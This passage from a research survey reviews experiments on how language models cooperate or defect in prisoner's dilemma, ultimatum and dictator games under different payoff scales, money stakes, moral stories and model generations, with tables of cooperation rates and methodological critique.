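Huynh and colleagues offer four possible reasons why the scale matters.

One possible explanation is that the rest of the prompt doesn't scale. The story, the persona instruction and the goal are the same at λ = 0.01 and λ = 1,000, and a model may give the payoffs more weight relative to this text when the numbers are larger. The changing effect of the persona instruction supports this idea. But if the persona simply mattered more at small scales, its effect would be stronger in the usual direction, and in Claude and Gemini 3.5 the effect reversed.

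Another possibility is that models process small decimals differently from whole numbers. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "0.06" breaks into different tokens from "6". Much of the change happens at or below λ = 1, as this would predict. In a small check on Gemini 3.5, Huynh and colleagues wrote the payoffs with three decimal places instead of two, which changed cooperation by about 1 point. Moving from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1 with three decimals changed it by 9.6 points, so an extra zero at the end is not the cause. The check doesn't rule out a wider problem with decimals, because 0.60 and 0.600 both begin with a zero and a decimal point.

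Differences in post-training are a third possible explanation, since models from different companies respond so differently to the same persona instruction. *CoopShift* found that post-training made small models' choices more sensitive to the payoffs, which fits this explanation. Post-training could have this effect by teaching a model to follow the persona more closely or to associate large numbers with important decisions, so this explanation is compatible with any of the others.

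Finally, models may have learned from human writing that people behave differently when more is at stake. In experiments with people, raising real stakes usually has a modest effect, which appears when the sums are large compared with the participants' incomes and goes in much the same direction each time for a given game. The models' choices shifted in different directions, mostly between scales that no person would treat as different stakes, so any human response they learned was distorted.

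A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would run the game with and without the story and persona instruction, keeping the payoffs and the goal the same. In each version, it would state the same penalty in two units, such as 0.5 years and 6 months, to change the number without changing the stakes.

| Explanation | Effect of the scale without the story and persona | Same penalty in another unit |
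|---|---|---|
| The rest of the prompt outweighs small numbers | Shrinks | Choices change |
| Models process small decimals differently | Remains | Choices change |
| Models learned a response to stakes | Remains | Choices stay the same |

Running all of this on the base and post-trained versions of one open-weight model would show whether post-training creates the effect. Huynh and colleagues also propose a version with no numbers, where the prompt only ranks the outcomes from best to worst. This would show how each model plays without a payoff scale, as long as the model answers without reasoning in writing first. When Kundu and colleagues gave only rankings to models that could reason in writing, the models made up their own payoffs.

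## Stakes described as money, harm or survival

Experimenters can also raise the stakes by saying what the payoffs are, such as rupees, customers or a company's survival. Multiplying points gives a player no reason to choose differently, but a sum of money or a described harm can change what the player values, so a model that reacts to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Models do react, often strongly, but larger sums of money changed their choices erratically. Most experiments that put the game in a story changed the topic, the players' relationship and the moral wording along with the stakes.

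### When a larger sum can justify a different choice

When the payoffs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are money instead of points, defecting is still the dominant strategy for a player who cares only about having more money, however large the sums. Defecting leaves that player with more money whatever the partner does, and more is still better even if each extra rupee is worth less than the last.

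A player that cares about its partner as well as itself can have a good reason to react to the amount at stake. Suppose each player receives X rupees and either keeps them or gives them up so that the partner gets 2X. The payoffs are then T = 3X, R = 2X, P = X and S = 0, which is the example matrix in money. Suppose also that both players start with 100 rupees of their own, that doubling a person's money always does them the same amount of good, and that the player values good done to its partner at 60 per cent of the same good done to itself.

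With X = 1, this player cooperates whatever the partner does. With X = 10,000, it cooperates only if the partner does. If the partner keeps, giving would cut the player's money from 10,100 rupees to 100 and only triple the partner's, which is already 10,100. If the partner gives, keeping would raise the player's money by only half, from 20,100 to 30,100, and cut the partner's from 20,100 to 100.

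A described harm can reverse which action is dominant. If defecting injures outsiders, and the player counts that injury as a loss of h points, defecting in the example matrix earns 3 − h against a cooperator and 1 − h against a defector. Cooperating earns 2 and 0 respectively, so it is dominant once h exceeds 1. An experimenter who counts only the points in the matrix would record cooperation as a mistake.

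### What larger sums do to people

Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) had 162 Japanese students play 30 one-shot games with the payoffs above, where X was 100, 200 or 400 yen. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), who repeated the experiment with language models in *Homo-Silicus*, report that the students cooperated less when the stakes were higher. In studies of television game shows, List (2006) found that stakes had no important effect on cooperation in *Friend or Foe?*, while Darai and Grätz (2010) found less cooperation over larger sums in *Golden Balls*.

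Andersen and colleagues (2011) tested a much wider range of stakes, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, in villages in Northeast India. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The average offer fell from 24.2 per cent of the sum at the lowest stake to 12.1 per cent at the highest, and responders became less likely to reject low offers. Rejecting the average offer would have cost a responder about 23 minutes' local wages at the lowest stake and nearly 200 hours' at the highest. Only 24 proposers played for 20,000 rupees, so the figures for that stake are imprecise.

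People in these experiments could lose real money by being generous or by punishing an unfair offer. A model gains or loses nothing, even when the prompt promises it 20,000 rupees, so it isn't ignoring a real incentive, as a person would be, if it makes the same choices at every stake. If its choices change as people's do, it may have learned from human writing how people behave. A fairer comparison would be with people answering questions about imaginary money. The sums do matter when a model spends a real user's money, but the experiments with yen and rupees don't test that.

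### Models playing for yen and rupees

The 2024 study tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so it is now mostly of historical interest. None of the models reproduced the human decline in cooperation. ChatGPT-4 cooperated at a low and nearly constant rate, and the other two cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100.

The order of the games had a clearer effect than the amount of money. Each prompt contained all three games, and Polachek and colleagues found that every model cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the stakes. An experimenter who always listed the stakes from small to large would have seen models cooperate less as stakes rose, as people do.

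In a second study, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) avoided this problem by giving only one stake per prompt. They asked ten models to act as proposers in the dictator game, where the other player must take whatever the proposer gives, and in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer. For a proposer who wants only money, keeping everything is dominant in the dictator game. The ultimatum game has no dominant offer, because the best offer is the smallest one the responder will accept. A proposer who wants money and fears rejection should therefore offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game.

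The prompts used Andersen and colleagues' instructions and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. The table shows the average ultimatum offer and then the average dictator gift, both as percentages of the stake. Nearly every figure for a model comes from about 300 replies, half of them to a prompt that gave the model 493 rupees of existing wealth.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
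|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ultimatum only) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 / 6.3 | 38.9 / 20.7 | 38.7 / 19.6 | 28.1 / 12.7 | 10.1 / 16.0 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 / 49.0 | 18.2 / 48.3 | 32.1 / 49.7 | 25.3 / 47.6 | 20.1 / 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 48.2 | 35.5 / 46.1 | 37.3 / 42.7 | 28.1 / 46.8 | 37.4 / 47.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 / 45.7 | 44.3 / 38.5 | 42.6 / 12.7 | 41.8 / 26.7 | 48.2 / 46.8 |
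| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 / 5.5 | 1.3 / 14.4 | 0.3 / 11.7 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 / 34.4 | 34.6 / 22.7 | 36.6 / 24.8 | 36.9 / 13.1 | 34.0 / 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 / 0.1 | 2.8 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 0.0 | 2.2 / 0.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 / 25.4 | 0.5 / 47.0 | 19.0 / 30.9 | 0.5 / 44.8 | 0.3 / 24.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8 / 4.5 | 37.0 / 10.1 | 7.8 / 1.4 | 13.5 / 0.5 | 12.9 / 0.0 |
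| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 / 50.0 | 40.0 / 50.0 | 40.0 / 20.0 | 30.0 / 35.0 | 35.0 / 50.0 |

(The study calls two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the technical identifiers it lists are those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.)

Only five models generally offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.1. The other five mostly offered less. GPT-4, for example, gave away about half the money when the other player had to accept, and between 17 and 32 per cent when the other player could refuse and leave it with nothing.

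Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five models fail to distinguish the two games. The prompts may partly explain this result. Both include advice to give as little as possible, but the ultimatum prompt has a longer argument for it, which includes the point that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. A model that followed this argument could offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the rules.

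Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose ultimatum offers fell with every increase in the stakes, as people's did, but its offers started at 6 per cent and ended at zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies are the clearest evidence that the amounts did not work as stakes. In the dictator game it gave exactly half in every reply at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, and exactly a fifth in every reply at 2,000. A player who became less generous as the sums grew would not return to an even split at the largest one.

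The prompt also gave models conflicting instructions, telling them to respond as if they were human and then advising the least generous choice. In one reply, DeepSeek-R1 went back and forth between offering 1 rupee out of 20, as the instructions recommended, and offering 5 or 8, the amounts it attributed to people. In another version, the experimenters ended the prompt by repeating the instruction to respond as a human. This raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by an estimated 30 percentage points, more than any change in the stakes did.

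### Moral settings and the threat of bankruptcy

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) sets the repeated prisoner's dilemma in three business stories. In one, rival AI companies choose whether to train on people's private messages. In another, makers of a household cleaner choose between a safe formula and a cheaper, harmful one. In the third, two business partners who have signed a contract to pool their earnings choose whether to report them truthfully or report zero. A neutral version has no moral setting, and none of the prompts includes a goal.

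In the stories about rivals, the companies share N customers equally if both behave well. If only one cheats, it gets three quarters of them. If both cheat, a scandal cuts the total to 60, which they share. With 88 customers, the payoffs are T = 66, R = 44, P = 30 and S = 22. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when N is between 60 and 120.

Nine models each played against one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected, with five runs per condition. Half of the conditions added a survival rule, under which a company that earns less than 20 in any month goes bankrupt and the game ends. The table gives cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma as percentages, averaged over both opponents from the published results. The last two columns are also averaged over the three stories.

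| Model | Neutral, no survival rule | Moral story, no survival rule | Moral story with survival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28 | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 61 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 58 | 18 |
| o3-mini | 34 | 28 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 27 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The moral stories had a large effect on four of the models, but this was not an effect of stakes alone. The stories also gave the players jobs, made them rivals or partners, named a victim and used words such as "privacy-violating" for one of the options. The neutral version had none of these, so comparing the two versions can't show which of them mattered.

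The survival rule comes closer to isolating the stakes, because it adds one rule without changing the story. But it also changes the incentives, since only cooperators risk failing it. A company that behaves well while its rival cheats gets a quarter of the N customers, which is below 20 whenever N is less than 80. A company that cheats always gets at least 30. The rule therefore strengthens a player's existing reason to defect.

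Claude 3.7 Sonnet reacted most strongly to the possibility of bankruptcy. Its cooperation with a rival that always respected privacy fell from 100 to 1.7 per cent, even though that rival never put it in danger. Caution could explain an early defection, before Claude knew how the rival would behave, but Claude kept defecting and profiting while the rival cooperated.

GPT-4o's response to being cheated depended on the story. Without the survival rule, it cooperated in every round with a partner who kept the contract and in 7 per cent with one who broke it. In the privacy story, it cooperated more often with a cheating rival (75 per cent of the time) than with an honest one (40 per cent). It may have cooperated with the cheating rival to avoid harming users, or to avoid the scandal that follows when both cheat. The 40 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from two runs in which GPT-4o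 always cooperated and three in which it never did.

Backmann and colleagues also put the three stories into a two-player public goods game, where models cooperated more. But these versions don't multiply contributions, so contributing can't increase the pair's total money. High contributions are therefore better evidence that models follow the norm in the story.

Even that norm depended on how the prompt presented the choice. When DeepSeek-R1 had an honest partner and could report any amount, it reported all its earnings in every round. When the prompt listed "true earnings" and "zero earnings" as two options, it almost always reported zero. Backmann and colleagues suggest that listing the dishonest option may make it seem legitimate. The payoffs also differed, so the wording may not fully explain the change.

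### One-shot dilemmas in generated stories

When a study uses only a few stories, an odd detail in one can distort the results. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 one-shot dilemmas for each combination of ten topics, three relationships (allies, enemies and neutral acquaintances) and two kinds of world (real and imaginary). They gave it the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 but told it to express them through the events of the story. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama were then told to ignore any future consequences and choose an action.

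As expected, both models cooperated most with allies and least with enemies. GPT-4o cooperated with 72 per cent of allies, 61 per cent of neutral players and 44 per cent of enemies, and Llama's rates were 54, 49 and 40 per cent. The next table gives cooperation rates, in per cent, for six of the topics.

| Topic | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 70 | 74 | 75 |
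| Global politics, 20th century | 59 | 57 | 48 |
| Business | 67 | 63 | 54 |
| US business | 43 | 38 | 30 |
| Social events | 66 | 48 | 45 |
| Sport | 50 | 44 | 26 |

Stakes probably don't explain why models cooperated more over world affairs than over sport. All three models cooperated less when the setting was the twentieth century than when it was the twenty-first, though wars and alliances were no less serious then. Cooperation rates also differed widely between the two business topics. Competition is normal in sport and diplomacy favours agreement, so the topic suggests how to behave whatever the stakes.

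Some stories also left out part of the game. In one, two prime ministers decide whether to endorse a candidate in the 2020 US election. The story gives the outcome for a leader who endorses alone but omits the temptation payoff, which is what the other leader gains by staying neutral. Without it, a reader can't work out that defection is dominant, and a model that cooperates has not rejected a dominant action. Swapping the labels A and B changed the decision in 15 per cent of cases for Claude and Llama and 21 per cent for GPT-4o, so even complete stories would not give precise defection rates.

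### High-stakes safety scenarios

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, checked the structure of their games more carefully. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, and used GPT-5.1 to write and filter 1,535 scenarios covering six kinds of game. Of these, 490 are one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and a separate program confirmed that the payoffs in all 490 satisfy T > R > P > S.

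In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Accelerating alone gives the minister's country a military advantage, and limiting alone leaves it exposed. If both accelerate, they end up worse off than if both had limited. Each model gets the scenario from each side in separate prompts, which describe the payoffs only in words. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model cooperated on both sides.

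| Model | Cooperated on both sides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 |

The average is 47 per cent, but cooperation rates for single decisions would be higher because one defection is enough to exclude a scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt told them to maximise points, so neither model's cooperation rate carries over from one prompt to another.

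Cobben and colleagues then removed the stories from the same 490 games and showed models only the payoffs. On average, both sides defected in 91 per cent of these games. The payoffs were the same, so the stories must account for most of the cooperation. But removing a story removes the danger, the characters, their relationship and the moral language together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them led models to cooperate.

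A smaller change was to add the numerical payoffs to the stories. This lowered the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Models in the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash were among those that changed most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. The stories described the same danger with and without the payoffs, so the shift came from making the scenario look more like a game.

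Cobben and colleagues treat the models as advisers to the person in the story. An adviser might reasonably recommend limiting autonomous weapons because they could kill civilians, whose deaths don't appear in either player's payoff. The models' cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they missed the dominant action.

The dataset can't show whether cooperation rises with the severity of the harm. GPT-5.1 scored each scenario's severity from 1 to 10, but no scenario scores below 3. Cobben and colleagues use the scores only to describe the dataset because nobody checked them independently. A direct test would keep one story fixed and change only the number of civilians endangered by an arms race, for example from ten to ten thousand. A model that chooses only by its own side's payoff should defect at both numbers, while one that gives weight to the civilians could defect at ten and cooperate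 at ten thousand.

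## Differences between model families and generations

Models given the same prompt can cooperate at very different rates. In Affonso's comparison of 25 models from seven developers, published in April 2026, GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 per cent of decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 per cent. Affonso concludes that the developer matters most, although models from the same developer often differ as much as models from rival ones, and the largest models did not face the same opponents as the smaller ones.

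### Twenty-five models in 38 games

The models made 826,990 decisions in 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and coordination problems, and social dilemmas. The cooperation rates are averages over ten of these games, although one of Affonso's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the ten are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of people go.

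Defection is not the dominant strategy in every one of the ten games. In the bar game, for example, the better choice depends on what everyone else does. One of the prisoner's dilemmas has payoffs of T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points each per round, compared with 3 from steady cooperation. A low cooperation rate therefore isn't always a sign of selfish play.

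Models differed much less in coordination and strategic depth than in cooperation. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games such as guessing two thirds of the average guess. For cooperation it is about 0.5, calculated from the published rates. The choice of games may explain some of the agreement on coordination, because one of the six coordination games is matching pennies, in which two good players match about half the time.

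The table gives, in per cent, each model's overall cooperation rate, its cooperation rates after the other player had just cooperated and had just defected, and its opponents' cooperation rate. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Played other models | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Opponents' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 50 |
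| Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking) | Yes | 39.3 | 67.9 | 3.7 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 72 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Yes | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Yes | 15.1 | 35.0 | 5.9 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 | 52 |
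| GPT-4.1 | No | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 68 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Yes | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 31 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5.3 | No | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Yes | 26.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 62 |
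| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Yes | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 | 46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 37 |
| Ministral 14B | Yes | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 47 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Yes | 49.4 | 70.7 | 7.4 | 62 |

The developer matters less in these figures than in Affonso's account. The average cooperation rate is 30 per cent for the OpenAI models and 35 per cent for the Google models, while models within each family differ by about 50 points. Across all 25 models, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in cooperation rates. Randomly assigned developer labels would account for 25 per cent on average, because there are seven developers and only 25 models. Anthropic's larger models are the only family that clearly stands out.

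Turning on extended thinking made little difference to cooperation, which changed by half a point in Claude Haiku 4.5 and two points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without extended thinking, the models could still write out their reasons before choosing, so the test did not compare reasoning with no reasoning.

Nearly all the models cooperated less after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso calls the Claude models "strict reciprocators" and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", which forgive in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. The two groups are not clearly separated, since GPT-4.1 meets the numerical definition of a grudge-holder but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. The figures cover only the reply to the previous round, so they can't show whether a Gemini model keeps punishing a partner who has gone back to cooperating, as grim trigger would.

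### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation. The Mini models' cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1) and 6.3 (GPT-5), and the Nano models' rate fell from 15.1 to 1.5. Google's Flash models cooperated more with each generation, with rates of 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0, 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 in Gemini 3.

Different opponents don't explain these trends, because all of these models were in the group that played one another and the trends also appear in their replies to a cooperative move. After the other player cooperated, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 11 per cent, while the Flash models' cooperation rate rose from 13 to 84 per cent.

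The number of games in the cooperation analysis ranges from 262 for Qwen to 616 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although all sixteen models would have about the same number if each had met every other model equally often. Affonso may have counted each pairing only for the model listed first, in which case some models' rates depend more on games against fixed opponents than other models' rates do. The four Flash entries have similar counts, as do the five small OpenAI models, so comparisons within each of these groups are safer than comparisons between them.

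Neither trend extends to the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7 per cent of decisions, GPT-5.3 in 23.0 and GPT-5.4 in 48.4. At Google, cooperation fell from 56.2 per cent in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. As of April 2026, OpenAI's newest small models rarely cooperated, but its models in general had not stopped cooperating.

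Affonso also overstates what a user would notice after an upgrade, writing that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. It defects slightly less than twice as often, at 93.7 per cent compared with 49.7 per cent. The figure of 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

De Melo and colleagues found no such split between companies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated at similar rates. GPT-5.2 is a full-sized model, so this result doesn't contradict the fall in the Mini and Nano lines, but it is another reason not to assume the fall applies to the whole family.

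None of the studies in this section tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Results change so much between neighbouring versions that the older rates are a poor basis for predicting how those models play.

### Small and large Claude models

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 per cent of decisions and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model of the same generation, in 70.4 per cent. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. However, Haiku played against other models as well as fixed strategies, while Opus and the other eight frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, because they cost 10 to 30 times as much to run.

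The opponents cooperated with Haiku in 50 per cent of rounds and with Opus 4.5 in 73 per cent. If a model reciprocates, the same model will cooperate more in the second situation.

Haiku's opponents cooperated less often than Opus's, and the models' replies to each kind of move allow a rough correction for this difference. After the opening move, Haiku cooperated in 36.9 per cent of decisions and Opus in 67.2 per cent, a gap of 30 points. If Haiku had faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's and replied to each kind of move as before, its rate would have been 51.4 per cent and the gap 16 points. If Opus had instead faced opponents as uncooperative as Haiku's, its rate would have been 47.4 per cent and the gap 10 points. Roughly a third to a half of the gap therefore remains after the correction.

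This correction may go too far, because some fixed opponents, such as tit-for-tat, cooperate in response to the model's own cooperation. Opus's behaviour therefore caused part of the friendlier treatment it received. Comparing opening moves avoids this problem because neither model has seen its opponent act yet. Opus 4.5 always opened with cooperation, while Haiku's overall rate implies that it did so in about 66 per cent of games.

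The mix of games could still explain part of that difference. The prisoner's dilemmas had 13 fixed opponents each and most other games had three, so prisoner's dilemmas probably made up a larger share of Opus's games than of Haiku's. Affonso's public dataset includes Haiku's games against the fixed strategies, and comparing the two models on those games alone would show whether the mix matters.

GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.4 also faced different opponents, and the same correction supports a difference between them. Against GPT-5 Mini's opponents, GPT-5.4 would have cooperated in about 24 per cent of decisions after the opening move, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 5 per cent.

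### What models do in the last round

Players in all these games were told the number of rounds in advance, so in the tenth and last round of a prisoner's dilemma, defection was the dominant strategy for a player who wanted only points. In the studies that Affonso cites, people still cooperate about 10 to 20 per cent of the time in such a round. The table shows cooperation rates, in per cent, for three rounds.

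| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates to the end, Gemini 3 Pro cooperates at first but always defects in the last round, and GPT-5 Nano defects throughout. Against a partner who reciprocates, Gemini 3 Pro's strategy earns far more than constant defection, so GPT-5 Nano's strategy is not the most rational one.

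Cooperation patterns don't group by developer. GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in the last round almost as completely as the Gemini models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at nearly the same rate over ten rounds (69.0 and 70.9 per cent), but in the tenth round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often as Sonnet 4.6.

Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for the Claude models, one they pursue for its own sake. But Opus 4.6 cooperated in only 4.5 per cent of decisions after an opponent had defected, so it does not value cooperating with everyone. A simpler explanation is that it responds to the previous move and ignores the round number. If 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, its usual responses would produce the 56.9 per cent cooperation rate seen in round ten. Affonso accepts that the models may not apply backward induction to these choices.

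### Strategies written before the game

Other research has models write a whole strategy in advance instead of choosing one move at a time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 of each. GPT-4o then turned the descriptions into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

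They used these programs to simulate a population of twelve players, each assigned one of the three attitudes. Before every match, each player draws a random strategy with its attitude. After all the players have met, one is copied, with higher total payoffs making a player more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a random player. This repeats until every player has the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population, so a population split equally among the three would become entirely aggressive a third of the time.

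In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows the percentage of runs in both studies that ended with only aggressive players. For the "revised" columns, the model criticised its first draft and rewrote it.

| Model writing the strategies | Equal start | Equal start, revised | Eight of 12 aggressive | Eight of 12 aggressive, revised | Eight of 12 aggressive, with errors |
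|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if payoffs made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 19 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 4 | 22 | 28 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 16 | 36 | 50 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 23 | 12 | 59 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 21 | 24 | 56 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 27 | 36 | 62 | 63 |

Aggressive strategies did worse than chance from an equal start for every model. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who keeps defecting soon provokes retaliation and earns little. GPT-5.4 Mini's first-draft aggressive strategies averaged about 1.1 points per round across the three types of opponent, while its cooperative ones averaged 2.3. Revision usually helped aggressive players because the rewritten strategies cooperated more. In the last column, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being the wrong one, which makes it harder to tell deliberate defection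 from a mistake.

These results are weak evidence of a model's own tendency to cooperate, because the prompt tells it which attitude to adopt. They show how well the model writes each kind of strategy. The neutral strategies are better evidence. When two neutral strategies played each other without errors, they cooperated in at least 99 per cent of moves for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both Gemini models, and in 88 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 Mini was also one of the models that always defected in a one-shot game when told to maximise its points. The prompt for the neutral strategies mentioned 1,000 rounds and left out that goal, and either difference could plausibly explain why GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated more.

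Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with the model's developer. The table provides limited support for this. With first drafts and an equal start, the only significant differences were between Gemini 3.1 Pro and each of the other three new models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also from Google. When most players started out aggressive, revising the strategies raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure from 12 to 59 per cent, a larger difference than any between the four models' first drafts, which ranged from 12 to 36 per cent.

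Part of any change between generations could also come from coding, because GPT-4o wrote all the programs in the 2025 study, while each company's own model wrote them in the newer one. Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 simulations per condition instead of 100. This makes the percentages for those strategies more precise but, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges, doesn't show how much the percentages would change if the models wrote new strategies.

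Zúñiga Bolívar also points out that Payne and Alloui-Cros found the same pattern of aggressive Google models and cooperative OpenAI ones. The two models behind most of that contrast differ in the same direction in Affonso's data, where Gemini 2.5 Flash has a rate of 28.5 per cent and GPT-4o Mini 50.3 per cent. But their newer counterparts differ the other way, with Gemini 3 Flash at 56.8 per cent and GPT-5 Mini at 6.3 per cent. So the studies agree about particular models from 2024 and 2025.

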